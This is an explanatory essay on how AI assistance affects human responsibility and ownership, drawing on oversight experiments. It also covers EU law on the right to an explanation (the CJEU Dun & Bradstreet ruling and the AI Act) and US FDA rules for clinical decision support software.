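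These answers are limited because every alert in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians did not have to decide whether conflicting explanations meant that an alert was false. They also tended to prefer explanations that matched their own thinking. One doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Judging explanations this way is reasonable for finding something worth checking but, as with heatmaps, it is a poor test of faithfulness.

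One junior doctor worried that outputs from such tools would become "bargaining chips" within clinical teams, because colleagues trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. If two methods give different reasons, a clinician could choose whichever supports their side of an argument. A colleague can still settle the disagreement by examining the patient, but a loan officer usually has no equivalent check. The reason a refused applicant hears could depend on whether the bank's software uses LIME or SHAP.

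## The drone experiment: how much choice a person needs to feel responsible

Matschak and colleagues measured how much responsibility people assigned to an AI but did not vary how much choice people had. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied choice in *Don't blame me* by asking 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone while an AI blocked some of their options. Blocking dangerous options can make a task safer, but the researchers wanted to know whether it also makes overseers feel less responsible when something goes wrong.

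### Ten emergencies

Participants watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying itself. Near the end of each video, an alarm sounded and the screen highlighted the readings that signalled trouble, such as a low battery, strong wind or nearby trees. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at another location. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. They then explained their reasoning in writing and learned whether the drone had crashed.

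One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, the AI greyed out all but four, two or one. The AI was simulated, and in the first nine emergencies it always left the one action that would save the drone. For the two- and four-action groups, it also left tempting wrong actions, the ones people had most often chosen in an earlier study.

The researchers made every action in the tenth emergency lead to a crash so that all participants would experience at least one. Otherwise, people whose only available action was always correct would have had almost none. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Other statements covered whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented or foreseen it, and understood why it happened.

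### When only one action was left

People with one action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also saw less of a causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Faas and colleagues report significance tests but no group averages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

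It is also unclear whether people with one action held the AI more responsible. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the paper's results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ. If the summary is right, people with one action felt less responsible without holding the AI or the developer more responsible.

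The one-action group was also the only group that saved significantly more drones, as expected, since its only action was always correct. Cutting the actions from six to two removed four wrong answers, but it neither improved accuracy significantly nor reduced felt responsibility. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. In this experiment, though, the restriction made people more accurate only when it left them no choice between actions. If the AI never errs, an overseer with one action can only do harm, by refusing it or running out of time, and if the AI does remove the right action, the overseer cannot save the drone.

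*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other results from the same experiment. People with one action decided faster, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. The gap in autonomy was less than half a point after the first emergency and between 0.7 and 1.0 points after the fifth, so a short test could miss much of the effect. The paper also describes a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to regain influence over the outcome. A bank that restricts its staff to prevent errors could therefore get less reliable data.

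### A crash nobody could prevent

Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash. People who had several actions to choose from still felt more responsible for it, presumably because they believed another action would have worked. The experiment therefore shows that felt responsibility depends on how much choice people think they have, which may differ from how much they really have.

The groups also had different experiences before the last emergency. People with several actions had already crashed drones through their own mistakes and may have assumed that they had made another, while people with one action had seen it work almost every time. The lower ratings from people with one action may partly reflect surprise that the AI had failed, and we cannot separate that effect from the lack of choice in this design.

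Faas and colleagues worry that designers will offer sham choices, such as one sensible action and one absurd one. In their own experiment, the option to reject every action was a sham choice because it could not save the drone, and participants took it in fewer than 2% of decisions. An employer could use sham choices to make staff feel and look responsible for outcomes they could not affect. A meaningful choice must include at least one alternative that could lead to a better result, and the person needs enough information and time to recognise it.

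The participants were laypeople watching videos, and no real drone was at risk. Feeling responsible may also do little to change behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

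### How observers divide responsibility

Judges, managers and members of the public usually assess a decision that someone else made. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults to read about a fictional legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Each person read one of three versions:

- **Low AI:** the AI searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation.
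- **Moderate AI:** the AI wrote a recommendation with reasons, which the reviewer could check, revise or reject.
- **High AI:** the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Low AI | Moderate AI | High AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was the reviewer's own | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| The reviewer had control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
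| The reviewer was responsible | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| The AI was responsible | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's responsibility fell more between the low and moderate versions (1.12 points) than between the moderate and high versions (0.57 points), even though the reviewer in the moderate version could still reject the recommendation. Observers may therefore start to excuse a person as soon as an AI makes the recommendation, while the drone overseers felt less responsible only when they had no alternative. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

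Liu and Li's results cannot show which feature mattered, because three things changed together: what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how easily the reviewer could intervene. If the AI did most of the analysis but the reviewer had a full day to re-examine the evidence, observers might or might not hold this reviewer as responsible as the one in the low-AI version. To find out, researchers would have to vary the AI's role and the reviewer's authority separately.

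Another problem is that participants rated the reviewer's control just after reading that the reviewer could inspect and override the AI's work, so their ratings may mainly show that they had understood the story. The ownership ratings record what observers thought about a fictional person, so they don't measure felt ownership and are closer to a public judgement about attributability.

### Choosing and authoring

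In the survey by Wei and colleagues, people still felt ownership of AI-assisted work when they had led, revised or rewritten it instead of merely approving it. Two respondents who had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw felt that books with AI-made pictures were their own because they had supplied the vision. Rejecting a poor draft could also strengthen ownership, because it helped people work out what they wanted. But respondents chose which tasks to describe, and the ones they disowned were often chores such as routine emails. People may put less effort into work they never wanted to own.

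The negotiation experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. Its 800 participants spent 15 minutes preparing to negotiate the delivery of food aid to a refugee camp. One group worked without AI and another had a chat assistant. A third group received a finished AI analysis, laid out in a template that professional negotiators use. A fourth started with the same template empty, and the AI filled it in as they talked to it. This group could apply or reject any changes the AI proposed to existing text.

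| | No AI | Chat assistant | Finished analysis | Template filled step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant points covered | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Felt ownership (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

People prepared better with AI but felt less ownership of the result, while their sense of control hardly changed. The fourth group had the most say over how the analysis developed, yet felt no more ownership than the group given a finished analysis. Deciding what the AI should write and whether to keep it was apparently not enough to make people feel the text was their own.

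Participants in the drone task only had to choose an action, whereas many professional decisions also involve writing. A caseworker who picks the outcome but lets an AI draft the reasons might feel responsible for the outcome without feeling that the reasons are their own, even though the reasons are what they would have to defend.

Ownership was still above the midpoint of the scale in every group. The comparison between groups is also less reliable than random assignment would suggest, because the final analysis included only 800 of the 1,712 people who started, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% across groups.

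### Why people resist algorithmic advice

People sometimes want an adviser who can share the blame. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 participants rated how responsible human and algorithmic advisers seemed, then chose between them for a medical or financial decision. They saw the human advisers as more responsible, and this affected their preference for a human. Making it harder for participants to pass on responsibility changed how responsible the human advisers seemed, but not how responsible the algorithmic ones did.

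This is compatible with the car-price experiment, since people may hand some responsibility to an AI they are given but prefer a human when they can choose. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion may want someone who will stand by the decision with them, which a better explanation from the software would not provide.

People also resist algorithmic advice because they are attached to their own work. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is better than human judgement. In the usual test, people make a forecast and then decide whether to replace it with an algorithm's. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that this test partly measures people's reluctance to give up something they have made. People also know how they reached their own forecast but not how the algorithm reached its own.

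Kotzian and colleagues instead gave business practitioners two ready-made forecasts to use in making their own. One came from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm. Participants showed very little aversion to the algorithm, although they were less likely to recognize the better-performing forecaster when it was the algorithm than when it was a person. Explaining a forecast made people slightly more likely to use it, with a similar effect for human and algorithmic forecasts. The researchers did not measure ownership. They inferred its role from the weak aversion among participants who had not first made their own forecast, but aversion may also have been weak because people have become more used to algorithms since the early studies.

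### Deciding before the advice appears

Some designers use this attachment by having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, as ONCOCIN did with doctors. Researchers now classify such designs as cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people to get them to think before accepting advice.

In a 2021 experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove, with these three designs combined.

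| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. Judging by the figures, people with forcing designs were right on about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. They apparently rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, as one would expect if they had become attached to their own answers. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting.

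Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The benefits were more consistent for people who enjoy thinking hard, but these people liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals may put up with this friction in high-stakes work, while consumers usually abandon systems that take effort to use.

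Newer tests with clinicians are less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American doctors on difficult cases, using a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss diagnoses with them. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI scored 75% on their first answers and 82% after revising them. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first seems to have made doctors somewhat less accurate on the parts that mattered most for treatment. However, the AI alone scored 87%, so it made few errors that doctors could have caught by thinking independently.

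The trial also revealed a problem with using the AI as a second opinion. The developers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis. When an AI has been influenced in this way, its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right than an independent opinion would be. A hospital could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answers until the AI has produced its own.

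Committing to an answer first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreting X-rays gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

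None of these experiments measured whether people felt the final decision was theirs. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's should strengthen that feeling, because people put effort into their own answer. It also gives them reasons that don't depend on the AI, which makes them more answerable if they keep their answer. If they switch, they need a reason for switching, and the AI may not have given them a good one.

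### Adjusting the output and writing reasons

Another approach is to let people change the AI's output. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues argued in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Allowing small changes may increase use without making the decision much more the user's own. If a loan officer can move a risk score by only two points, and the bank refuses anyone more than ten points over the limit, the officer has only a sham choice about most applicants. Wei and colleagues' respondents kept ownership by making much larger changes, rewriting whole drafts.

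A third possibility is to make people write down why they accept the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice as one way to make users think, but warns that too much friction can tire people and reduce their performance. The Allegheny screeners already found it tedious to justify their overrides.

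After every decision in the drone experiment, all participants wrote which information they had used and why the other actions were less suitable. Those who had only one action available still felt less responsible than the others. Writing reasons evidently did not make up for having no choice, but because everyone wrote them, the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped preserve a sense of responsibility.

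Written records can still help a forum judge a decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. If a patient is harmed, a hospital could then see whether the doctor had the right answer and abandoned it, or never had it. The final decision alone would not show this. But doctors who know about this record may become more reluctant to change their minds, even when the AI is right.

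## The Austrian credit refusal: what explanation the law requires

A hospital can make its doctors record their reasons, but people affected by a decision rarely see such records and usually have to ask for an explanation. An Austrian woman asked for one after a mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Her dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court set out what a company must explain when software makes a decision about someone.

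### A €10 contract and a secret score

The woman, known in the proceedings as CK, had failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had calculated a score predicting how she would behave as a customer, and the phone company turned her down because of the score.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but in October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

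CK won, but she received nothing more, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. These items included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

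According to the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, she was a very good credit risk, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different result from the one that counted against her, so the Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. In 2022 it asked the CJEU how much explanation the GDPR required.

### What the company had to explain

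The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The words "actually applied" in effect mean that the explanation must be faithful to the process the company used. If the refusal was based on a different score from the one the company had described to CK, the company must explain how it reached the score it used.

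The Court did not say how closely an explanation must match the model. SHAP scores can misrepresent a black-box model, so a company that uses them to explain its model might unknowingly give a clear answer that fails the Court's test.

Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people use their other GDPR rights to put their own view and contest an automated decision. They cannot do this well without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK could have received everything on the expert's list and still not known why she was refused, much like Susan with her ranking tool's code.

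A company must explain its decision even if its model is complex, but it need not disclose the whole algorithm. The ruling on formulas likewise concerns complex ones. If a lender used a short formula with two factors, the formula and the applicant's figures might be the clearest explanation, which is one of Rudin's arguments for interpretable models.

The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold explanations as trade secrets. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow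 such a blanket rule.

Secrecy may therefore still limit what CK learns, but the company can no longer set that limit alone. A judge who sees the formula can also check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not do herself. The CJEU only interprets the law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what she should receive.

### When a score is itself the decision

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone company had refused the contract, so it was unclear whether the scoring company had made an automated decision. The CJEU had answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

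SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court disagreed, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind the ruling. First, the German court had found that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so in practice the score determined the outcome. Second, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank usually could not explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated it.

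Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these obligations now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

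Whether Article 22 applies to a company's score therefore depends on how its customers use the score, not on whether the company calls it decision support. Suppose two banks buy the same score. Staff at the first reject everyone below a cut-off, while staff at the second read each file and often approve people with low scores. The agency is making automated decisions about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. A contract clause calling the score "advisory only" would not change this if the first bank ignored the clause.

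Cases between these two banks are harder to judge. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny, whom EU law does not cover, usually followed their tool's high-risk flags but overrode many of them. If a European lender treated a credit score the same way, it is unclear whether it would be drawing strongly on the score.

Under the ruling, if a bank gives its staff real discretion, its decisions are no longer solely automated, and its applicants may lose the GDPR's right to an explanation even though the score still influenced the result.

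### Explaining what would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

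To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered version of the applicant's data, x′, that gets the desired result while staying as close as possible to the real data, x. It does so by making this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first part grows as the output moves away from that target, and the second grows as the altered data move away from the real data. The computer gradually increases λ, the weight on the first part, until the output is close enough to the target.

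Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance d like this:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median. Dividing by it makes an extra €1,000 of income count as a small change if incomes vary widely and a large one if they hardly vary. Explanations found with this measure also tend to be short because they change only a few features.

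The choice of distance measure strongly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. With a cruder measure, one answer was an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the measure above, one Black student would have needed to score 33.5 on the exam and be white.

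That answer showed that the model used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model did not use it. A counterfactual describes one way to get a different result, and the model may also depend on factors that the counterfactual leaves out.

### Choosing among true explanations

Suppose, with an invented formula, that a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 50:

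score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments

An applicant earns €24,000 and has missed one payment. The score is 48 − 5 = 43, so the lender refuses.

| What could have been different | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €27,500, one missed payment | 55 − 5 = 50 | Accepted |
| Income of €25,000, no missed payments | 50 − 0 = 50 | Accepted |
| Income of €24,000, no missed payments | 48 − 0 = 48 | Refused |

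The lender could truthfully tell the applicant either that an income of €27,500 would have been enough or that €25,000 with a clean record would have been.

The distance formula alone does not determine which explanation to give, because the distances depend on which customers the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the typical gap in missed payments is 1, and the typical gap in income across all customers is €7,000. The first explanation has a distance of 3.5/7 = 0.5 and the second 1/7 + 1/1 ≈ 1.14, so the first is closer. If the lender compares the applicant only with other low earners, whose incomes typically differ by €2,000, the distances become 3.5/2 = 1.75 and 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5, so the second is closer, although neither the applicant nor the scoring formula has changed.

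An applicant who expects a pay rise may find the first explanation more useful. But if the recorded missed payment is a mistake, that explanation gives the applicant no reason to look for it. Correcting the mistake would not be enough to get the loan, but it would reduce the income needed from €27,500 to €25,000. The applicant could still find the error by using a separate GDPR right to see the data the company holds about them.

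The lender's interests may differ. An applicant who receives both explanations can work out that one missed payment counts as much as €2,500 of income, which reveals part of a formula the lender may want to keep secret. An explanation that mentions only income is also harder to dispute. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several varied counterfactuals, but the CJEU did not say how many a company must give or who should choose them.

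Counterfactuals can also mislead people about what to do next. Wachter and colleagues' method treats the features as independent, so it may suggest a higher income even though changing jobs to earn more would shorten the applicant's record with one employer. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment and may have to wait until it no longer counts, by which time the lender may have changed its model.

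People may also want different things from an explanation depending on their role. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios. Doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than doctors were. Perhaps patients want to know what they could change, while doctors want to know what is wrong. Their satisfaction does not show that either group understood the AI's output better.

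### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Its strictest rules apply to the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides duties between providers, which develop or sell a system, and deployers, which use it. In CK's case, the provider would roughly be Dun & Bradstreet and the deployer would be the phone company.

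Under Article 13, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. It must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding what it can and cannot do, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

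Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies even if an employee made the final decision, so it could fill the gap that the GDPR leaves when a bank gives its staff real discretion. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

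In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives as the reason that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For credit scoring, the position in December 2026 is:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | Whoever makes the decision, including some credit agencies | May 2018 |
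| Make the output interpretable and supply instructions (AI Act, Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Design for human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent overseers and inform applicants (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but open to dispute |

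From 2 August 2028, Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 86's start date is uncertain because the EU postponed only some of the Act's rules. *Article 113*, which sets the dates, delays three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, while an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment.

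Existing systems may be exempt for longer. The amending regulation confirms that any type of system on the market before the high-risk rules apply has a grace period until someone significantly changes its design. A credit agency could therefore keep selling an old model after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Enforcement may also be slow. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) predicted that most member states would miss the August deadline for setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

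One duty towards users already applies, but it has been weakened. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July they have only had to take measures to support this knowledge, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A loan officer may therefore work with a score for another year with little legal assurance of being able to interpret it.

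### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues concluded that no binding right existed. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued the same year that the binding right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounted to a right to an explanation. The CJEU's 2025 judgment in effect adopted Selbst and Powles's view, using the recital to interpret the binding article.

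Wachter and colleagues had also listed practical obstacles: the right would cover only fully automated decisions, complex models are hard to explain, and companies want to protect their secrets. The Court has reduced each obstacle by treating some scores as decisions, refusing to accept complexity as an excuse, and letting judges examine trade secrets.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help people much even if it existed, and warned of a "transparency fallacy". Individuals must exercise such a right themselves, and they often lack the time, money and expertise to do so. An explanation of one decision also reveals little about harm to a group. A woman who learns why a lender refused her cannot tell from that alone whether its model refuses women more often than men. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in independent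 certification and in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

CK's experience supports the point about burden, because few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for as long as she did. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the Vienna court still had to decide what she would receive.

One reply is that her persistence benefited others, because credit agencies across the EU must now be ready to explain their scores. Another is that companies should explain decisions without being asked. Wachter and colleagues propose that companies send counterfactuals with every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a person was also involved. This would remove much of the burden, but it would also let companies choose which counterfactual each person sees.

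Neither reply deals with harm to groups. Wachter and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics on this point, since they think large-scale statistical analysis is better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. That supports requiring audits as well as explanations. CK's complaint was about her own refusal, and an audit showing that the model was fair on average would not have answered it.

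### Can the lender's employee justify the refusal?

Suppose a loan officer writes to the applicant in the invented example that they scored 43 against a pass mark of 50 and would have passed with an income of €27,500. The letter is short, clear and true, and could well satisfy the CJEU. But if the applicant then asks why one missed payment should count as much as €2,500 of income, the officer can only repeat the formula, as a doctor using MYCIN could only repeat the tetracycline rule.

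To justify the refusal, the officer would need evidence that people with missed payments default more often, and by roughly as much as the formula assumes. The officer would also need a reason for the pass mark, which reflects a value judgement about how many reliable borrowers to turn away to avoid bad loans. If the bank's managers did not explain that judgement to staff, the officer signs a refusal based on the managers' values without knowing the reasons for them.

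If an outside agency calculates the score, the officer may be unable to explain it. The bank does not know the agency's formula, and the agency may not know why the bank chose its pass mark. Article 86 requires the bank to explain the main elements of its decision, but Article 13, which should oblige the agency to help the bank interpret the score, does not apply until December 2027.

Article 86 could nevertheless make the officer more answerable, because "the main elements of the decision" should include any reasons beyond the score. An officer who had considered the applicant's savings and steady job could explain why these did not outweigh the low score. An officer who had considered only the score would have to admit this, which would be evidence that the bank draws strongly on the score and that Article 22 applies. The bank therefore has a reason to let its officers review files properly,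 but also to have them record considerations that played no part in the decision.

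## American doctors: the duty to check the software's basis, and who is blamed for errors

EU law gives people like CK a right to have an automated decision explained to them. By contrast, under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided the professionals can review the basis of its advice for themselves. The exemption is valuable to software makers, who may otherwise need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling their product. The Act does not require doctors to check the advice, but the exemption is based on the assumption that they will.

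### The four criteria

Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patients' records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
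4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it when deciding about a patient.

The FDA published its reading of these criteria in 2022. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) that, under this reading, software failed the third criterion if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a specific output, such as a patient's risk score for a disease. Another law firm, King & Spalding, objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the statute contains no such conditions.

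The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It is not legally binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the January revision with the 2022 version:

| Criterion | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Recognised a range between a single measurement and continuous monitoring | Adds that routine vital signs taken at separate visits are generally not a pattern |
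| 2. Medical information | The kind that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients | Other information can count if accepted sources show that it is relevant to care |
| 3. Recommendations | Software with a single specific output or a risk score fails | Specific outputs still fail, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
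| 4. A basis open to review | Disclosure that developers found almost impossible to provide | A similar list, with a summary at a level of detail that suits the user |

The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not accepted that single-output software meets the third criterion. The agency has only chosen not to act against some of this software, and could reverse that decision.

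### Why urgent and image-based tools fall outside

Under the new policy, a company can sell software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said how short the prediction period must be for the software to be regulated.

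The FDA treats urgent tools differently because of automation bias. A professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and so is more likely to accept it. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the agency no longer considers time pressure under the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. One of the guidance's examples of a device is software that, like Sepsis Watch, detects sepsis and alerts a professional. MYCIN would probably count as a device too, even though doctors could read its rules, because meningitis needs urgent treatment.

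Software that analyses images fails the first criterion for the exemption, and the FDA has regulated it as a device for many years. Software that reads X-rays would not be exempt even if it explained its output with a perfectly faithful heatmap. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can qualify, because a professional has already interpreted the image.

### Explanation as the test of who decides

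The fourth criterion uses explanation to test whether the clinician still makes the decision. If a doctor can see why the software recommends a drug and judge whether the reasons are good, the choice rests on the doctor's judgement and the FDA does not need to regulate the software. Otherwise, the software has too much influence on the decision to go unregulated.

However, the statutory test depends on what the software's maker intends, and doctors may behave differently. Software does not become a device just because doctors at one hospital accept every recommendation without reading the reasons. For credit scores, by contrast, the EU's highest court considered how strongly lenders draw on them in practice.

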